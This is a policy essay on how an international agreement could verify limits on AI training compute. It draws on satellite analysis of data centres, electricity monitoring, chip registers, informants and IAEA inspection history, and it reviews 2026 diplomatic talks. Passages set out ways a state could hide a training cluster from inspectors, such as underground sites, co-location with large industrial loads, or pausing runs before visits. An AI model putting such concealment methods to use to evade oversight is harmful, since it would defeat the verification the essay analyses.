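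In 2003 Iran renovated a workshop in Tehran, the Kalaye Electric Company, before it let inspectors take samples, but the samples still contained enriched uranium. Iran said the highly enriched particles had come from abroad on second-hand centrifuge parts. The IAEA compared the particles with parts from Pakistan and found that Iran's explanation accounted for most of them. A particle is evidence of what has touched a surface, but inspectors need other evidence to establish who enriched the uranium and where.

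Computing leaves no comparable residue. A chip used to train a forbidden model is physically the same as one used to answer customers' questions, and its memory empties when the power goes off. An operator can remove all the remaining evidence by destroying the drives that held the logs and weights. An AI inspectorate would therefore have to detect a secret project from its outward signs, mostly while it was still running.

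### Measuring a data centre from above

Large data centres are easy to see. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that distinguish them from warehouses in satellite images: cooling equipment on the roof or around the building, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Analysts count the cooling units and their fans to estimate how much heat they can remove, and from that how much power the computers inside use. They then estimate the number of chips from the power and the types of chip the owner was probably buying at the time. Permits and company statements help them correct the result.

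Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is a good test because the owner gives outsiders little help. On 6 November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that it held the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with computers drawing 170 megawatts (MW). Analysts often measure computing power in H100s, which perform roughly like the example chips in the earlier calculations. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) gives the evidence building by building. Satellites photograph different colours at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves a coloured smear. These smears on the cooling towers, along with parked cars and finished paving, showed which buildings were running. Water vapour over another building's towers suggested that it was still in use.

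Epoch AI estimates that four out of five of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which for Horinger means between about 120 and 240 MW. That is accurate enough for many purposes. At a third of their peak rate, 81,000 H100s would complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about six weeks, and an error of a factor of 1.4 would change this by a couple of weeks. Construction also provides early warning, since Huawei cleared the land in October 2023, 20 months before the first building was operating in June 2025.

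Outsiders can measure the Horinger site well, but they did not have to find it, because Huawei broke ground there after an official ceremony and the local government announces its progress. Epoch AI usually learns of a site from news, companies or other databases before it looks at pictures. On 3 December 2026 it estimated that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 per cent. Much of the rest is in ordinary sites that it has not yet covered because it gives priority to the largest. It also warns that many sites below 100 MW may be missing, and that a standard Amazon building can house tens of thousands of chips with no obvious cooling equipment outside.

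### The size at which outsiders lose sight

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, put the lower limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100s, because a site of that size needs cooling towers or a large chiller plant, which look odd beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

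The 10 MW figure comes from a single study, in which image-recognition software identified every data centre above that size and missed the four below it. The study tested the software on pictures of buildings, which is easier than searching a country. If a country had a million large buildings and the software wrongly flagged one in a thousand, inspectors would have a thousand false leads to follow. But intelligence agencies have better pictures than the public and may find smaller sites.

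The table compares this limit with the cluster a secret developer would need to finish a run in a year. The figures are based on the example chips running at a third of their peak rate, with about 1.3 kilowatts per chip.

| Size of run | Chips needed for a year | Power | Visible to satellites if nobody hides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> operations | about 95 | 0.1 MW | No |
| 10<sup>25</sup> operations | about 950 | 1.2 MW | Unlikely |
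| 10<sup>26</sup> operations | about 9,500 | 12 MW | Probably |
| 10<sup>27</sup> operations | about 95,000 | 120 MW | Yes |

Training a 2026 frontier model takes a site near the smallest size that satellites can find. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so someone with the same methods could train one within a year on fewer than 9,500 chips, or within two years on half as many. If the compute needed for a given ability continues to halve every eight months, matching a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations now will take about 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> in a year. That requires about 3,400 chips and 4 MW, well below what satellites can find.

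Two difficulties for a secret developer make the problem less severe. The developer would need extra computing for experiments and might not know the best current methods, so its project would probably use several times as much computing as one efficient run. It would also have to start early and choose methods that would stay competitive, because a long run loses its value when someone else finds better methods.

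Koopmanschap and Barten compare four draft agreements that would forbid training runs above limits ranging from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> operations. Satellites could help to enforce a limit of 10<sup>27</sup> but would be almost useless at 10<sup>24</sup>, the limit in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide. A state could put the chips underground or in an old factory that already has large cooling towers. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders could not rule out a concealed cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though the upper end would be difficult to hide. A state might also sink the computers in the sea, where water would carry the heat away. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether anyone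 could do this at the scale of frontier training. Laying power cables to the site would require ships, which satellites can track.

### Following the electricity

Electricity, unlike model weights, is conserved. The power entering a local line equals the power its customers use, plus small losses in the wires. If metered use plus these losses is less than the supply, someone is taking the difference. Utilities already use this kind of material balance to find thieves. In British Columbia, illegal cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s. By comparing readings across about 9,000 devices, the power company BC Hydro eventually cut the thefts by more than 80 per cent.

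*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) estimates that the stolen power went to about 4,000 sites that used 20 to 40 kilowatts each. Sixteen H100s with their cooling fall within that range at about 26 kilowatts, roughly the average use of 20 American homes. The case is therefore direct evidence that a utility can find loads this small if it looks.

A secret developer who pays for its electricity leaves no gap in the electricity balance, but its pattern of use is still unusual. Most businesses use much less power at night, whereas a training cluster runs around the clock. Parshall examined 796 metered buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts and found only six whose use was nearly as steady. A developer could run the chips only during business hours, but would then need twice as many.

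A cluster is harder to find when it shares a meter with a larger electricity customer, such as a cold store or a steelworks. Parshall assumes that nobody will notice the cluster if its host uses at least five times as much power. Inspectors would then have to visit a sample of possible hosts. In many of Parshall's scenarios, they would need to make around 30,000 visits a year, about as many as the US workplace safety agency makes, to have a good chance of finding one site of a hidden network. Large clusters have fewer hiding places. Under Parshall's more generous assumptions about chip performance, a run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations in two years needs about 20,000 H100s and 32 MW, and only about fifty American industrial sites are big enough to conceal that.

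The method suits a government searching its own territory for a private offender. It works badly when the government is the offender, because the government can falsify or withhold the utility's records. It could also generate its own power. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, within the output of the reactors on some aircraft carriers.

### Chips, staff and the finished model

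A chip register, which Scher and Thiergart prefer to a search for secret data centres, would not cover chips that were smuggled or sold before it began. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, who expect further work to leave around a million unexplained. Most of those probably belong to ordinary small customers, but a million chips would be enough for about a hundred clusters of 9,500.

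A data centre also needs transformers, chillers and network switches, and Baker and colleagues suggest collecting information from the companies that supply them. This would resemble the reports on equipment exports under the Additional Protocol. But the orders for a cluster of 9,500 chips would be hard to pick out. Horinger has 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, and a cluster of 9,500 chips would have less than 1 per cent.

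In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. An inspectorate could similarly watch for AI researchers who suddenly stop publishing or leave for unknown employers. This signal is weaker now because leading companies already keep much of their research secret. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) compares AI with past covert weapons programmes and concludes that AI research looks harder to detect, because it needs relatively few chips and only chips and data centres have a notable physical footprint.

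The last trace is what the finished model can do. The United States learned of the first Soviet atomic test in 1949 when an aircraft collected radioactive dust from it over the Pacific, days after the explosion. Similarly, the owner of a secret model would expose it by using it openly, for instance in cyberattacks beyond the ability of any known system. That evidence would come too late to stop the training. Inspectors also could not easily infer the size of a training run from the model's abilities, because a surprisingly strong model may result from better methods. A state that kept the model for its own research might never reveal it.

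### Informants and intelligence

Scher and Thiergart rate whistleblower programmes and interviews as likely to be effective, and cite strong precedent for both. People have often exposed nuclear secrets, but the record is mixed.

| Case | Source of the information | What it revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Israel, 1986 | Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician | Photographs of plutonium production at Dimona |
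| Iraq, 1991 | An Iraqi engineer who defected | Electromagnetic enrichment of uranium |
| North Korea, 1992 | IAEA samples and US satellite images | Undeclared plutonium separation and suspected waste stores |
| Iran, 2002 | An exiled opposition group | The enrichment site at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak |
| Libya, 2003 | US and British intelligence | Centrifuge parts and a weapon design |
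| Iraq, 2003 | Western intelligence agencies, partly relying on defectors | A revived nuclear programme that did not exist |

The IAEA's own measurements provided the first evidence in only one of these cases, and those samples came from a declared site. Libya had bought its equipment from a black-market network run by Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, and intelligence agencies had penetrated that network. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) lists Khan's network, Iraq and Iran among the cases that pushed safeguards beyond routine inspections towards open-source intelligence.

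Informants can also expose plans that left no trace. In 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, fled to Jordan. Iraq then handed over a large store of documents and admitted that in 1990 it had planned to make a bomb quickly from the highly enriched uranium in its inspected reactor fuel. The IAEA's accounts of this fuel had been correct because Iraq had not carried out the plan.

Many people would know about a secret data centre and could report it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* mentions researchers, operators, equipment sellers and cooling technicians. If 500 people knew about a site and each had a 1 per cent chance a year of telling an outsider, the chance that at least one would do so within a year would be over 99 per cent. With 30 people it would be 26 per cent, so a small cluster is harder to find through informants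 as well as through satellites. The calculation assumes that people decide independently, which they would not in a country where everyone feared the same police. Thousands of people worked on Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991, yet it stayed largely hidden until Iraq lost the Gulf War.

The same proposal argues that governments would sign a strict agreement only if concern about AI were already widespread, in which case some insiders would be willing to talk. That is plausible for companies and for open societies. But Vanunu spent 18 years in prison, so an agreement would need to give informants a safe way to reach inspectors and probably somewhere to live afterwards. Domestic police could also pose as buyers or recruiters to catch private groups looking for chips or staff, but they would be very unlikely to do this against their own government's project.

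Inspectors have to treat intelligence from other states with suspicion, since those states have their own aims and may be mistaken. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States gave the IAEA letters that appeared to show Iraq trying to buy uranium from Niger. The agency's experts quickly established that the letters were forgeries, partly from mistakes in officials' names. In the same weeks, inspectors visited suspected sites in Iraq and found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. Their finding was correct, and they could make it only because Iraq had let them in. A report of a secret server hall would need the same kind of on-site check.

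## Inspection rights, consent and what follows an alarm

A state that accepts safeguards agrees in advance on when inspectors may come, where they may go and what happens if it refuses them access. An AI agreement would need similar terms, whatever instruments its inspectors used.

### What inspectors may do

INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's model for agreements under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, provides for three kinds of inspection.

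| Inspection | Purpose | Where inspectors may go | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc | To check the state's first declaration, or a shipment abroad | Wherever the declaration or the checks on it point to nuclear material | One week, or 24 hours for a shipment |
| Routine | To check later reports against the records and the material | Only the "strategic points" that the state and the IAEA have agreed for each plant | 24 hours at plants and sealed stores with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, otherwise one week |
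| Special | To follow up an unusual report, or information that the IAEA finds inadequate | Other places, in agreement with the state | As soon as possible after the two sides have consulted |

At the agreed points, inspectors may examine records, make their own measurements, watch staff take samples and ask for duplicates. They may not operate the plant or give its staff orders. The state may send officials to accompany them, and it can turn down individual inspectors. The IAEA's governing board considers these refusals only if they are repeated and get in the way of inspections. In September 2023 Iran used its right of refusal to bar about a third of the most experienced inspectors assigned to it. A government that wanted to weaken AI inspections could similarly turn down the few people able to read its developers' code.

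The agency may make some routine inspections without notice, but otherwise the operator has at least a day to prepare. A data centre operator could stop a forbidden training run within seconds of being notified and resume it from the last saved weights after the inspectors left. Visits would still be useful for counting chips and examining seals, but evidence of what the chips had been doing would have to come from equipment that stayed on site.

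INFCIRC/153 lets a state take nuclear material out of safeguards for a military purpose that the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows, mainly to fuel submarine reactors. The state has to tell the IAEA how much material is involved, but the agency may not ask for classified details. No state has yet used this exemption, though Australia and Brazil, which both plan nuclear-powered submarines, have begun to discuss it with the agency. A similar exemption would do far more damage in an AI agreement, because it would let a government move a forbidden training run to a military data centre, where it would probably prefer to carry it out.

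### Access without giving away secrets

The IAEA may not pass what it learns to any other state, and only staff who need the information may see it. Its board receives only what the agency's work requires. If a state considers a plant's design especially sensitive, inspectors must study the documents on the state's premises. A state can also ask for a separate material balance area around a secret step in a process, so that inspectors measure the material going in and coming out without seeing the step.

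Centrifuge plants needed more elaborate arrangements, because seeing a centrifuge up close could help someone copy it. A 1983 compromise between the IAEA and the countries with such plants allows inspectors a limited number of unannounced visits to the centrifuge halls each year, but gives the operator up to two hours to cover sensitive equipment before letting them in. Brazil hid the centrifuges at its Resende plant behind panels. After months of argument in 2004, the agency accepted an arrangement that let inspectors examine the pipes around the centrifuges but not the centrifuges.

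These compromises work because inspectors at an enrichment plant need only a few facts, above all how enriched the uranium is, which they can measure from a pipe. Inspectors could count chips in a similar way, with everything covered except the servers they had picked. Training runs are harder to check, because rerunning a sample of the work requires the code, data and weights that the developer most wants to hide. Metering a hall's power and network cables would be closer to Brazil's panels, but would reveal much less about the training than rerunning part of it.

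A state can also ask for different terms when circumstances change. After the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA (2025) said it was ready to discuss new inspection arrangements that took account of Iran's security concerns, if they were consistent with the existing agreement.

### What the system costs

INFCIRC/153 limits the effort that the IAEA can put into routine inspections. For a plant that handles plutonium in bulk form, the limit is

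inspector-days a year = 30 × √*E*

where *E* is the plutonium that the plant holds or handles in a year, in kilograms, whichever is greater. An inspector-day is up to eight hours of access for one person. A plant that separates 8,000 kg a year can therefore receive about 2,700 inspector-days, or seven inspectors every day of the year. The limit for a power reactor is 50.

Under this formula, a plant ten times as large gets only about three times as much inspection, although the error in its material balance is about ten times as large. Negotiators should not copy the formula for data centres, because the number of random checks needed to find a hidden training run grows in proportion to the number of chips.

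The whole system is small. IAEA inspectors spent just over 14,000 calendar days in the field in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International. In 2024 they carried out more than 3,000 inspections and other checks at over 1,300 sites, an average of between two and three per site. The agency's regular budget for safeguards was about €150 million a year in the early 2020s, plus voluntary contributions. Each state pays for its own accounting system, and the IAEA pays for any extra measurements its inspectors request.

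An AI inspectorate of the same size could make monthly visits to 200 sites of 100,000 chips each and physically check 230 chips per visit. Each visit would take one inspector about a week, for a total of about 12,000 inspector-days a year. If the chips cost $30,000 each, the agency's annual budget would be about a twentieth of the value of the chips at a single site, which is $3 billion.

Governments may still not pay for inspections. For most of the time since the mid-1980s, member states have kept the IAEA's budget nearly flat after inflation, while the amount of nuclear material under safeguards has continued to rise. To monitor the 2015 Iran agreement, the agency created an office of more than 250 people, most of whom it moved from other safeguards work without permanently replacing them.

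### North Korea: a successful detection

When inspectors raise an alarm, the IAEA first asks the state for an explanation. If the explanation is inadequate, the director general reports to the board, which has 35 member states. The board can act without proof that anyone diverted material, as long as the agency is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion". It can cut off the agency's technical help, ask for the return of equipment and report the state to the UN Security Council, which is the most the IAEA can do on its own authority.

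North Korea tested this procedure almost as soon as it let inspectors in. In May 1992 it declared about 90 grams of separated plutonium. Within months the IAEA found that its samples did not match the declaration, and it asked to see two suspected waste stores that could have resolved the discrepancy. This was only the second special inspection the IAEA had sought, and Romania's new government had invited the first.

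| Date in 1993 | Days since the request | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 9 February | 0 | The IAEA asks for a special inspection of the two sites |
| 25 February | 16 | The board gives North Korea a month to comply |
| 12 March | 31 | North Korea announces that it will leave the treaty |
| 1 April | 51 | The board reports North Korea to the Security Council |
| 11 May | 91 | The council calls on North Korea to reconsider and to comply with safeguards |
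| 11 June | 122 | North Korea suspends its withdrawal, a day before it takes effect |

The inspectors never got into the two sites. In 1994 North Korea unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor in a way that destroyed evidence of how much plutonium it had made. That October it agreed with the United States to freeze the reactor in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. The deal collapsed in late 2002. North Korea removed the agency's seals and cameras, expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb on 9 October 2006. Five days later the Security Council imposed its first broad sanctions on the country.

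The measurements were right and early, and governments had fourteen years to act on them. They used some of that time well. The reactor could make roughly 6 kg of plutonium a year, so the eight-year freeze prevented the production of about 48 kg, or six significant quantities. Two much larger reactors were never finished. But North Korea was also seeking centrifuge technology in those years, and the freeze did not cover the plutonium it already had.

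An AI inspectorate would have far less time. In the earlier example, 100,000 chips complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 35 days. If inspectors noticed such a run on its first day and followed the 1993 timetable, the run would end two weeks before the board reported it. The evidence would probably also be weaker, because a gap in chip-hours has many innocent explanations, whereas the isotopes in North Korea's samples were hard to explain away.

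An agreement could shorten the procedure by fixing the consequences in advance. An operator that could not explain a gap within, say, five days might have to shut down the site until it did. Some honest operators would then lose weeks of work to false alarms, and governments would have to accept that before knowing whose data centres would be affected.

### Inspection by invitation

The five recognised nuclear-weapon states accept IAEA inspection only under voluntary-offer agreements. Each state lists the civilian facilities it is willing to open, and the agency chooses which of them to inspect. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the IAEA concluded for 2024 that nuclear material in the selected facilities had either stayed in peaceful use or been withdrawn as the agreements allow. A state could move plutonium from one of these facilities to a weapons plant without breaking its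 agreement if it followed the withdrawal procedure.

President Johnson made the American offer in 1967, largely to answer complaints from countries such as West Germany and Japan that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage. None of the offers was meant to keep the nuclear-armed states that made them from building bombs. The American offer was a reasonable way to share the burden of inspection, but it would fail as a model for AI because inspectors would see only the data centres that Washington and Beijing had chosen to list, and either government could take one off its list before beginning a forbidden training run.

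The procedure after an alarm would be no better, because the five nuclear-weapon states are the permanent members of the Security Council and each can veto its resolutions. If an AI agency reported the United States or China to the council, that country could block any penalty the council proposed.

Other treaties have treated the great powers more equally. The United States and China both belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, and its inspectors routinely visit chemical plants in both countries. But American law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, and no member has ever used its right to demand a short-notice "challenge" inspection of another's territory. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants for 13 years. China has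 never joined a nuclear arms treaty of that kind.

A US–Chinese agreement on AI could follow the missile treaty and do without a world agency. Each side would inspect the other, and if one cheated, the other could stop complying too. This threat would deter cheating only if the honest side could catch up. If a few months' lead in AI were enough to gain a lasting advantage, the right to resume training would be of little use by the time inspectors found the violation.

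The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a precedent for a narrower agreement that might be easier to reach. In the early 1960s the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, expected that eight more countries might have nuclear weapons by 1973. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes how the United States and the Soviet Union formed a "tacit partnership" to limit the spread while they continued to build their own arsenals. The United States and China might likewise cooperate to keep dangerous models from terrorists and smaller states without opening their own data centres to inspectors. Such an agreement would not restrict the race between the two countries.

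### Four positions on an agency for AI

Krawec takes no position on whether the world needs an IAEA for AI and looks for tools that could be used now. Krawec's top choice is a public database of news reports, research papers, patents and chip shipments, similar to the one IAEA analysts use, because independent researchers could build it without permission. Voluntary reporting by developers ranks second. Companies already publish "system cards" on the abilities and risks of new models, and the threat of legislation might persuade them to add compute figures. Krawec also proposes an international research body on verification, perhaps within an existing organisation such as the OECD.

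There is a strong case for starting this way, since a database costs little and does no harm. Its value depends on whether such tools work without inspectors. Krawec attributes the IAEA's reliability to its comparison of states' declarations, its own findings and outside reports. A database and voluntary reports would provide no equivalent of the agency's findings. Much of the news about AI companies comes from the companies themselves, so outside reports would often repeat their declarations.

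Belfield (2024) proposes a more ambitious plan in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. An International AI Agency would set safety standards, monitor whether countries met them, and help countries share in the benefits. It would grow out of the existing network of government AI safety institutes and would try out data centre inspections only in the last of five phases. A "Secure Chips Agreement" would deny the most advanced chips to countries that did not comply. Belfield argues that chips suit this purpose better than nuclear goods do, because each item on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three.

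Some object that the IAEA took decades to become effective. Belfield answers that its first safeguards covered only research and small power reactors, and that an AI agency could also start small. The comparison is fair, but IAEA safeguards improved most after Iraq showed how badly they worked, and an AI agency might not have time to learn from a failure of that size.

Belfield's plan depends on the assumption that frontier training will keep needing much more compute every few years. Belfield predicted runs of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations by 2030, in data centres drawing 5 gigawatts, and conceded that better algorithms or training spread across many sites would make the proposals "much less motivating". The modest compute used to train most of Anthropic's 2026 models is evidence against this assumption, although companies still buy all the chips they can.

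Belfield's argument also depends on governments accepting monitoring to keep their access to chips. That is plausible for countries that import them, such as the Gulf states. The United States controls the export of most advanced chips, so no agency could credibly threaten to cut off its supply, and the threat to China weakens as Huawei makes more advanced chips. The two countries would need other reasons to join.

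Brundage favours an IAEA for AI but doubts that it would prevent a crisis. Brundage wrote while bombs were falling on Iran, when almost nobody disputed the IAEA's main findings. Those findings did not settle what to do about a government that thought it might be safer with nuclear weapons. Inspectors also could not determine whether Iran had decided to build one, and American and Israeli officials apparently disagreed about this. Brundage expects a similar "last mile" problem in AI. An agency could track the ten largest data centres but might never learn that a company had switched off a safety feature because it slowed automated research.

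Brundage's case depends on governments sharing enough interests to agree on minimum standards. They probably share some, since hardly any government wants AI systems to escape human control or help people make biological weapons. Brundage also hopes that AI auditors could watch for violations too fast for human inspectors to catch. Both sides would have to trust the auditor, and China seems unlikely to admit an American model to its data centres, as does the United States to admit a Chinese one. Both might accept an auditor that they had both trained and examined, but nobody has built one.

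The critics reject the nuclear comparison itself. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn call the nuclear regime an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody else can get. They argue that AI has no such input, and they also point to its commercial value. Nuclear power supplies less than 10 per cent of the world's energy, whereas companies can use AI in almost any business and profit from spreading their models widely.

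The bargain behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty would be hard to repeat for AI. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and in return obtained a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to work towards disarmament. They could give up nuclear weapons and still have reactors. But an AI model that writes software for a bank may also be able to break into one, so a country that gave up the most capable models would lose much of what it wanted from AI. Few governments would sign such a treaty, and companies would be even less likely to support it.

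The objection is persuasive if nobody can separate the dangerous abilities from the valuable ones. It is weaker if the limits apply only to the frontier and slightly older models are good enough for most work, as Horowitz and Kahn suggest they may be, because a country would then give up only the last few months of progress. They also claim that AI's strategic value rises gradually, unlike that of a first bomb. If so, small violations bring only a slight advantage and inspectors can tolerate larger errors, though Horowitz and Kahn do not draw this conclusion. They allow, however, that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, might give its creator a lasting lead. In that case an agreement would be much more valuable, and much harder to verify well enough.

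They would rather build on national regulators and on bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets common standards for air travel. Those institutions deal well with products that everyone wants to be safe, but they have little experience with governments that are trying to hide something.

### What governments have agreed

None of the agreements on AI that governments announced in the autumn of 2026 provides for inspections.

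Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May but signed nothing, according to Stan (2026) in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. At a Washington summit in September, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, ABC News reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time.

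The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither side has explained how this will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Compliance would also be very hard to check. An officer who approves every target the software proposes is involved in the decision, and inspectors would find the same equipment whether or not the officer thought about each target.

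The incident channel is a more practical step. It resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. The two governments did not agree to inspect each other's missiles until 24 years later.

Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments on 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. They could start with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed "common methods to evaluate and verify risks", in the words of Xinhua's *UN chief calls for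 cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

Guterres's proposals, as reported, do not provide for checking whether a government has kept its promises under an agreement, which is different from verifying risks by finding out what a model can do. He did mention nuclear energy, but as an industry that had earned trust because governments held its companies to account. His term ends in December, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), so a successor will have to pursue the framework.

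Participants at the Barbados summit also proposed giving every country a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of chips, which is something like one half of the treaty's bargain. Nobody tied this to inspections, but a country that received chips from a pool would find it awkward to object to having them counted.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is narrower. Six countries and ten companies signed it on 9 November, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States or China. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web, but the call sets no common risk limits for testers to apply. In the United States, the agreement Trump reached with AI executives in September relies mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls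 for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

The European Union has legal powers that come closer to verification. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer, run its own evaluations of a model, using source code if necessary, and restrict the model's sale in Europe. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission does not need the consent of the developer's government, because the rules are a condition of doing business in Europe.

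That condition also limits the Commission's reach. A government laboratory that sells nothing in Europe has no reason to answer the Commission's questions, and a model that a company keeps for its own research may fall outside the law. The Commission has no meters in developers' data centres, so it relies on their reports to apply the Act's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. If a developer reported 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations after using twice as many, the Commission would have to find out from the company's documents or from a whistleblower.
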